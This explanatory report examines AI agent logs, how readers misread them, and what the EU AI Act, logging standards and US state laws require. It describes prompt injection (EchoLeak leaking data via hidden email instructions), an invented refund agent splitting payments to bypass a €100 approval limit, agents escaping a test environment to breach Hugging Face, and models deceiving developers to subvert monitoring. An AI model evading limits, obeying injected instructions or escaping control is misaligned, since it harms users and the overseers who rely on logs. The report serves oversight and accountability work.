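# AI agent logs: what regulators and other parties need from them, and whether they prevent misreading

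## What an AI agent log records and how it can be misread

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools. Agents book travel, repair programs and answer customers' complaints, often without a person approving each step. A log is the record that software automatically makes of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and when each occurred. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent may take several consequential actions before any human notices, so the people who oversee it need to know who uses it, where, how and why. Logs can provide some of this information, and lawmakers have begun to require them. EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging.

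Readers have to draw their own conclusions from a log. A misreading is a wrong conclusion about what an agent did, why, or what it would do in other situations.

### One run, step by step

At the centre of most current agents is a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. The model cannot pay a refund or open a file by itself. Ordinary code around it, the scaffolding, passes it inputs and carries out the actions it requests. A run goes roughly like this:

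1. The scaffolding assembles the model's input: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model generates text. Often this begins with reasoning text, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers or acts. It may end in a tool call, which is a request to a program, such as a search, a payment or a command.
3. The scaffolding picks out the tool call, applies whatever checks the developer coded, and passes the call to the tool.
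4. The tool acts and returns a result or an error.
5. The scaffolding adds that result to the input, and the model generates the next step.

The full ordered record of one run is its transcript.

The model produces the reasoning text and the tool call, but other code usually writes them into the log. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 90 studies and found that most logging systems sit inside the agent's own software and copy each event. Fewer record at the boundary, where requests leave that software for a tool, a gateway or the operating system. Boundary recording catches activity that the inner software misses, but it captures less context, so someone must work out afterwards which agent and task a request belonged to. Few systems combine the two. A tool's provider may also keep a log, though Chan and colleagues point out that the provider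 sees only the traffic to its own service, while whoever runs the agent can in principle see everything.

Sometimes the agent writes the log itself. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a person's smartphone reminders and, after every run, saves its decision and reasoning for each reminder. Users can edit the file that determines what it records. Such a log is the agent's own account of the run, so it deserves less trust than a record made by separate code.

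How much a log holds depends heavily on its settings. OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for software records, has a set of conventions called *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still marked as in development. By default, these leave out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are bulky and often sensitive. Developers must also turn on the recording of a tool call's arguments and results. By contrast, the audit framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores the complete input before each model call, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to memory and files. A researcher can then look up what the model received instead of inferring it from what the model did.

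### Four uses of a log

Someone assessing risk before any harm occurs needs logs of many runs, including uneventful ones, because a single transcript is of little use for this. The logs need to show which tools and permissions the agent had and what it tried without success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record even the plans an agent rejected.

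Monitoring needs far fewer entries but needs them immediately: the tool call, its arguments, and the limit that applies. Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring does not require storage. A filter on a messaging service can delete a harmful message without anyone storing the chat, and a monitor on an agent can stop a payment without storing anything. They think monitoring best suits clear rules, such as spending caps, because the software has to decide immediately.

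Explaining an incident requires the most material. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort possible causes into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or execute). They then match records to these causes. For instance, user prompts are relevant only to contextual factors, while reasoning text can be relevant to all three groups. The activity log does not contain everything an investigator needs. For example, browser snapshots from one session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier one.

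Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as a case study. It is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and mail. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot disclose private data. The researchers could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

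Assigning responsibility for an agent's action depends on log entries that an engineer fixing a fault might never consult. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file. Establishing who is accountable requires the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the approval status and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record permissions and reasoning less consistently than operations, so a log can be complete enough to reconstruct an event but not to establish who is accountable for it.

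### Missing events, false entries, misread entries

A log can mislead because an event is missing from it. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file while the customer's audit log showed no access to it. He recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could produce the gap at will by asking Copilot to leave out the link to the file. He had found the gap without looking for a flaw, so he concluded that it could also arise by chance. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly: an audit event existed but lacked the file's name. Either way, someone checking who had opened a personnel file could not have learned of the access from the log. Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman it had no plans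 to inform customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classes the episode as an AI incident because incomplete logs could hide a malicious insider's activity.

An entry can also be false, deliberately or by accident. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the field for the model's provider "may differ from the actual model provider", since many services share one interface and some pass requests on to others. Readers could also mistake inferred reasoning for the agent's own if it appears beside the original entries. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a tool that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning afterwards from its inputs and outputs.

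*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence. The usual defence is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later change creates a detectable mismatch. The cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that the agents themselves cannot tamper with. These protections apply only after an entry is written, so they do not correct one that was wrong from the start.

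Finally, a reader can misread an entry that is both true and complete. In a misreading of action, the reader is wrong about what happened. A tool call is only a request, so a reader who sees a call to delete a file but skips the error message below it will report a deletion that never happened. In a misreading of cause, the reader knows what the agent did but gets the explanation wrong. *Model Incrimination*, a machine-learning conference paper, is based on the point that a concerning act can have a cause as benign as confusion. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but a confused or mistaken agent could leave the same record.

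They also ran experiments on cases of this sort. In one, a model was asked to improve a company's funding email and came across a legal review revealing that the company's main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs, usually citing several motives at once. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%, a far larger drop than from any other single change. Ethics was not the motive the model cited most often, so someone who ranked the causes by counting stated reasons in the transcripts would have got the order wrong.

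The same experiment illustrates a misreading of tendency, where a reader takes one run as a sign of what the agent does in general. With the content held constant, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the recipient was the board, 29% when it was a reporter, and 11% when the recipients were landlords. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed it. A reader who saw only a single transcript in which Kimi warned the board could wrongly conclude that the model generally exposes wrongdoing.

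### An invented example: the €180 refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. (The shop, the log and the results below are invented.) The agent may pay refunds of up to €100 without approval. A customer wants €180 back. The scaffolding writes this log:

| No. | Source of the content | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop | System prompt: "You may issue refunds up to €100. Above that, request approval." |
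| 2 | Customer | "My order arrived broken. I want my €180 back." |
| 3 | Model | Reasoning text: "The limit applies per transaction. Two refunds of €90 are within it." |
| 4 | Model | Tool call: refund, order 4471, €90 |
| 5 | Payment tool | Result: paid |
| 6 | Model | Tool call: refund, order 4471, €90 |
| 7 | Payment tool | Result: paid |

Nothing here is false, and no action is missing. A monitor that checks each payment against €100 passes both, and a reader who does the same commits a misreading of action, because the customer received €180 without approval. (Under OpenTelemetry's default settings the log would shrink to two successful uses of a refund tool, with no amounts and no reasoning text, and even that much would be hard to see.)

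It is harder to tell why the agent split the payment. The model may have been trying to evade the limit, with entry 3 as a pretext. It may have interpreted the rule in a way the wording allows, since the shop never specified whether €100 meant per payment, per order or per customer. Or it may have followed a note written for some technical reason in the payment company's tool definition, such as "for amounts over €100, submit several payments".

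Entry 3 is consistent with all of these readings. Reasoning text may not reflect what determined the action, so its failure to mention a note is weak evidence that no note influenced the agent. The readings differ in who they suggest is responsible. If the agent was evading the limit, that points to the model's provider, and also to the shop for relying on a limit that no code enforced. If the ambiguous rule led to the action, that points to the shop alone. If the note did, that points to the payment company, or to whoever connected its tool without reading the definition.

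One further record could remove a reading at once. If the tool definition contains no advice to split payments, that explanation falls. The catch is that OpenTelemetry recommends against recording full tool definitions by default, on account of their size, so the shop may have to recover the version in force that day. If the note is there, the shop needs a rerun test, which repeats the run with one thing changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, provide a pattern. They edit a prompt, sample 30 responses, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. They rely on the measured rates and do not treat the written explanations built on them as ground truth. For the refund, the readings predict:

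| Change in the rerun | If evasion | If ambiguous rule | If advice in the tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now reads "€100 per order in total, over all payments" | Splitting continues | Splitting stops | Unclear: rule and advice conflict |
| Advice removed, rule unchanged | Splitting continues | Splitting continues | Splitting stops |
| Both changes | Splitting continues | Splitting stops | Splitting stops |

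The shop should also run the combined version, because Aditya and Gerson found that some causes show an effect only after stronger ones are gone. It should ignore small differences, because with 30 runs per version and rates near one half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 25 percentage points.

Even a clean result leaves some doubt about what the edit changed, a problem Aditya and Gerson raise about their own method. The new wording makes the rule clearer, but it also draws attention to splitting. A model that exploits vague rules and obeys explicit ones would stop just as promptly as one that had honestly misunderstood. Asking the model what the original rule means, with no customer waiting, would help. If it usually answers "per order" but acts on "per transaction" when someone wants €180, the rule's ambiguity seems a weak explanation for its behaviour. To establish that the agent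 evades limits in general, the shop would have to test other limits too, such as those on discounts or cancellation fees.

All of these checks require a reader with the necessary skill, access and time. The customer sees only two credits of €90. The payment company can see entries 4 to 7 but not the rule. A manager at the shop can read all seven entries but may never have heard of a tool definition, and Chan and colleagues warn that more detailed logs take more expertise and resources to analyse. An outside investigator with the skill to design the reruns needs the same model version and settings, and may arrive after the records have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, under agreements with some business customers, stored nothing.

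## What EU law and the logging standards require

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, sets a minimum period for keeping logs, so fewer investigators should find that the records have already been deleted. The minimum covers only high-risk AI systems and applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

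A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product laws, and some AI counts as high-risk because it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, under which a system whose intended purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III is not high-risk under that annex. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, which notes that the Act never mentions agents by name, tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", but this is too broad as a general rule. The draft guidelines treat agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so developers cannot avoid the classification by dividing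 the task among several agents. Having a human approve the result does not change the classification either.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a system already in service before its date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore install a hiring agent in mid-2027 and run it for years without having to meet any of the logging duties below.

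### Article 12: three purposes and one short list

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, calls for a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. To that end the system must be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
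- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces on a watchlist. The log must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. This list covers only inputs that produced a match, so the log need not include any record of a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise.

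For every other high-risk system, including agents, the provider has to work out which events are "relevant". Article 12 does not mention prompts, reasoning text or tool calls. Of the four uses of a log described earlier, it clearly serves risk assessment and monitoring. It serves the explanation of an incident only as far as monitoring requires, and assigning responsibility is not one of its purposes.

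Help Net Security reads the word "automatic" in Article 12 as ruling out manual documentation, which seems right. But the word does not rule out a log that the agent writes about itself, since the agent also writes it without human help. Article 12 does not distinguish such a log from one made by separate code.

### Keeping logs and handing them over

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Financial institutions can keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

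Both duties apply only to logs the party controls. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may have nothing to keep. A payment company whose tool the agent calls is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so neither article covers its records. According to Help Net Security, a firm that builds a high-risk agent on someone else's model takes on the provider's duties for the finished system, so it needs its own copy of the inputs and outputs. If the model's developer stores them for only 30 days, relying on that copy would leave the firm five months short of the six-month minimum.

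Under Article 21, a national authority that gives its reasons can require a provider to open the logs the provider controls, and the authority must then keep them confidential. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate. Article 21 gives no right of access to customers, rejected applicants or outside researchers. It only obliges the provider to give access to the logs, so an authority may receive gigabytes of machine-readable entries and have to interpret them itself. Help Net Security also asks developers whether they can keep logs "in a format a regulator can read", which is good advice but goes beyond what Article 21 requires.

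Vendors of logging software sometimes claim more for the Act than it contains. One claim is that companies must keep all logs for five years. The Act has no such general rule. The number probably comes from incident files: act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, discussed below, has a provision in almost the same terms. That period protects the file on an incident that somebody has recognised. If nobody recognises the incident, there is no file, and the underlying logs can disappear after six months. (Article 18 has a longer period still, ten years, but it applies to technical documentation and similar papers.)

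The text of Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs. Writing in Help Net Security, a developer building a tool that signs each log entry concedes that the words "tamper-proof" do not appear there. He still argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it silently and its owner cannot show otherwise, and that signed chains of entries will satisfy the article's purpose. But Article 12 is not a rule of evidence, and courts regularly weigh ordinary business records that someone could have edited. Nor would signatures be enough for compliance, because a log of irrelevant events would still fail however well it was protected. A provider may have good reasons to sign its logs, including the general cybersecurity duty in Article 15, but it can choose its own method.

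### Who has to get the reading right

Article 13 comes closest to dealing with misreading. It requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that allow deployers to properly collect, store and interpret the logs. Help Net Security suggests treating this as a technical integration guide for the logging layer. Such a guide would explain the fields and file formats, but it could easily leave out the cautions that a reader most needs about tool calls and reasoning text. Article 13 does not specify how much the instructions must explain.

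Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), and override or stop it. A system that scores job applicants outputs a number on a screen, but an agent's output may be forty tool calls that no person watched. Overseers can interpret those calls only by reading some form of log, so Article 14 arguably extends to an agent's logs, even though its drafters wrote about outputs.

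Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. These duties concern the conditions for reading a log correctly, but no article makes anyone answerable for the reading itself being correct. If a trained manager with decent instructions reads a log and blames the agent for something a tool's hidden advice caused, it is hard to say who has broken the Act. The deployer would be at fault if the manager had been untrained, and one could blame the provider if the instructions had left out the fact that tools can influence the agent.

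The Act requires a second person's check in one area, remote biometric identification. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify them. Their check covers the match but not the log.

Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to this work. According to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, monitoring software collects data from the system and converts it into indicators and alerts, and the people who watch them receive basic training in how the system works. Much of the interpretation then happens in advance, when someone defines the indicators. An indicator that counts single refunds above €100 would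 have stayed at zero in the refund example.

### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
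- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, it must do so at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days in the gravest cases, which under the Act are disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches that harm people across several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later, because finding the cause can require logs, input data, update history and help from other suppliers.

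So the duty to report depends partly on how the provider interprets its own logs. A provider that reads an incident as the user's mistake may decide that no causal link is likely, and the authority may then never hear of the incident from the provider or know to ask for the logs. But the authority may also hear from the deployer, because Article 26 obliges a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first and then the authority.

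The log may also stop too early, since it usually ends with the system's output. Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* notes that an inquiry may have to establish who saw an output, how that person interpreted it and what happened next, because the Act also covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor acts on a wrong recommendation. Article 12 does not expressly require logs to record anything about the person who sees the output, except in biometric identification.

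Article 73 does protect the system itself as evidence, which logs cannot replace. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this is a reason to do rerun tests on a copy and leave the original model version, prompts and settings unchanged.

Incidents involving several agents are harder to handle. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, which the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) presents as a way to detect risks early and ensure accountability. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple chain of cause and effect. They point to the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms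 reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Each station's log could show only a sensible response to a competitor. The Act itself is somewhat broader than the draft, because Article 72 also covers interaction between systems. But a provider can analyse an interaction only if it can see what the other system did, and it doesn't control the other company's logs.

It is unclear when these requirements start to apply. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone that article. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those apply, it is difficult to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

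### General-purpose models and the laboratory door

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can power thousands of different agents. These rules contain no counterpart to Article 12. Instead, providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

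The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document finalised in July 2025. Tech Policy Press counts more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident provisions. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard does.

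Signatories undertake to report, to the best of their knowledge, the chain of events that led directly or indirectly to the incident, and to describe the material that documents the incident and the model's part in it. They also commit to a root-cause analysis, which should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The deadlines resemble those of Article 73, with a five-day deadline added for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

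This goes well beyond Article 12. A company can hardly describe which inputs contributed to an output if it has not kept them. But the Code does not prescribe a method for establishing a root cause, so a signatory could quote the model's reasoning text as the cause and arguably comply with the wording without rerunning the episode.

These duties may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the incident duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market, and that OpenAI named a research model it had never released as the main driver of the intrusion.

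Legal commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), and it is unclear whether a model that breaks out of a closed test is then being tested in such conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data, and an unplanned escape fits that definition badly. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the incident, although future incidents may not have to be reported.

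The two positions may differ less than they seem to, because the main driver of an incident need not be the only model involved. If a released model also took part, its provider could have to report the incident for that reason, though the next incident might involve no released model. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble implies that the rules could still cover some internal use. It excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and when the rights of natural persons are unaffected. But a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

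The companies have been talking to the Commission anyway. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the companies' hacking incidents before the public heard, Foo (2026) reported on 31 July. OpenAI later filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. Nothing was stolen and no one has demonstrated measurable harm, and the Code's deadlines don't obviously cover a model that misbehaves without consequences. Such near misses may be as useful as disasters for learning how agents go wrong, but the Code asks for data on them mainly as background to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

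The Commission can also request information from companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in August, its first regulatory step under the Act. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which bears on how useful their logs will be.

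### The two logging standards

Article 12 gives so little detail that most of it will have to come from technical standards. When the Commission publishes the reference of a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. Two documents are meant to fill this role for logging. According to Smith (2026), *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act.

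The draft of the international standard, the ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), builds a log out of entries. An entry can have a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the content itself and a severity level. The draft then groups the triggers for making an entry:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software error, unusual input, possible attack, a user's request and its outcome |
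| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attack, unwanted bias, input outside the system's domain, drift in the model |
| Human oversight | Intervention by a person |

The organisation must consider risk when it determines which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which relevant ones to record. Its technical documentation must justify the criteria and cover such things as the accuracy of timestamps and what happens when the log's memory is full. An outside reader can then at least find out why something is missing. Linking entries to each other is mandatory only where risk management needs it, the system's purpose makes it relevant and the technology allows it. When an agent delegates work to other agents, tracing an action back to its origin often depends on those links.

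*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the information the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. That suits conventional software better than agents, which can do the wrong thing without producing any error. Both €90 refunds went through without errors, so a log built around errors would have shown nothing unusual, although the entries for the trigger and outcome of a user's request should have recorded the payments.

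The standard also contains an information model made up of event types and data structures. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the contents list of the German edition, places it in an annex marked as informative, so nobody has to use it. Two compliant logs can therefore look quite different, and an investigator will have to learn each one. The draft's introduction also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that the value of the log depends on whether people can interpret it. However, the draft defines a "log user" as any organisation or entity that accesses, reviews or analyses logs, whatever its skill.

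The European document, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event unusually broadly, including an expected change that does not occur. If an agent skips an approval request, the missing request could therefore be something to log. The definition of traceability is narrower. For the purposes of Article 12, it means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system ran in conformity with the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This may not cover the cause of a particular action, and the definition does not mention deployers or affected people among those who should be able to verify the system's operation.

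The draft's retention rules may be better than the Act's. Providers must assess the hazardous situations their system could create, and if the possible harm is irreversible, they must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For harms that emerge slowly, that would mean keeping logs for much longer than six months. Providers must also keep reassessing which events to log after launch.

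Neither standard had legal effect under Article 12 by December 2026. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. By mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, cited "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the form used for a finished edition, but still listed the European version as a final draft. So the international text appears to be finished or nearly finished. CEN schedules publication of 18229-1 for 30 May 2027, which would leave providers six months before the duties for Annex III begin. That date may be optimistic, since the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. EN 18286 is the only standard under the Act with a reference in the Official Journal, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it covers quality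 management.

Guidance on interpreting logs will be spread over several documents. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers transparency in Part 2, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists human oversight as Part 3, whose public enquiry ended on 7 October. Readers will need the separate guidance on logging, transparency and human oversight to learn what a log should contain, how the provider should explain it and who should be watching. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November that the Commission make the standards bodies' work more transparent.

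### The refund agent under Article 12

Article 12 of the AI Act would not require any logging by the refund agent, which paid a customer €180 as two refunds of €90, because handling complaints in a shop is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The shop would have to keep payment records for its accounts, but under the AI Act it could switch off the agent's logging.

The article has more force if a welfare office uses the same agent to decide on emergency benefits, with the same €100 limit. Annex III covers decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits. The text still prescribes no entries, so the following is a judgement about what the three purposes would need:

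| Item | Would Article 12 secure it? |
|---|---|
| System prompt with the €100 limit | Probably the version in force, since the office cannot monitor compliance with an unknown limit. The full text may sit elsewhere. |
| Applicant's request | Probably the fact of the request. The wording is open. |
| Reasoning text | No. The provider can choose. |
| The two payment calls | Very likely, with the amounts. |
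| The two results ("paid") | Very likely. |
| Tool definition, which the original log lacked | Arguable. |
| Approval request that never came | Arguable, and stronger if the European draft survives in its present form. |

A careful reader could use the payments, results and limit to work out what the agent did. The reasoning text and the tool definition matter most for finding out why, but they are the least protected.

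The logs should arguably include the tool definition. If the payment company added its advice to split large payments after the agent had passed its conformity assessment, and the agent then began to bypass the approval limit, the new advice might amount to a substantial modification. Article 12 requires that the system can record events relevant to identifying such a modification. The provider could answer that a change to another company's text is not a change to its own system. Article 25 also obliges the provider to agree in writing with suppliers of integrated tools on the information it needs from them, which could include notice of every changed definition.

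The logs might not even include full payment amounts. The European draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts financial damage only if it can lead to one of those. An applicant who receives €180 without approval has not been harmed in this sense, but one whom the agent wrongly refuses may have been. A provider that uses this definition to choose what to log could therefore record refusals in detail and payments sparsely. To insist on the amounts, the office would then have to rely on Article 12's third purpose, which is the office's own monitoring.

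## What other governments and sector supervisors require

The EU's AI Act lets an authority demand the logs that a provider controls. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but California's and Illinois' acts never mention agent logs, and New York's follows the same pattern. These states instead require developers to publish safety documents and report a narrow class of incidents. An official therefore gets an account of an incident that the developer writes after reading its own records. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside auditor.

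Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as versions of one template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The shop in the refund example falls outside all three, as do most businesses that build an agent on someone else's model.

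### Incident reports in three states

California's act came first, in September 2025. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
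- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

An episode like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would count only under the fourth heading, unless it caused deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. That heading depends more than the others on how someone reads a log. It does not require that anyone was hurt, so the transcript may be the only evidence. "Deceptive" describes why the model acted, but a confused agent can leave the same log entries as a deceptive one. The act does not define deceptive techniques, so the developer has to decide whether the model was deceptive or confused, and it files nothing if it decides the model was confused.

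A developer that reports an incident has to supply very little. California's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, lists the same four items for New York. Illinois requires the first three from developers, though its form also has a field for internal use. Neither California nor Illinois requires the developer to attach a log or to keep the logs on which its statement is based.

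The states differ more on timing:

| State | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
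| Illinois | 72 hours | When the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

(The New York row follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California and Illinois also have a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

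Under California's wording, the reporting clock arguably does not start while a company leaves its transcripts unread, even for a month, because the company has not discovered anything. In New York and Illinois, the clock may start once an engineer has seen the relevant log entries, even if managers are still debating what they mean. A 72-hour deadline leaves little time for rerun tests, so many first reports will contain a provisional explanation. California and Illinois let developers amend a report but do not require them to, so a wrong first explanation could stay on file. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must send updates and a final report.

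The public sees even less, because California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Both states will instead publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, California from 2027 and Illinois from 2029. A researcher may be able to count incidents from these summaries but could not check whether a developer explained an incident correctly.

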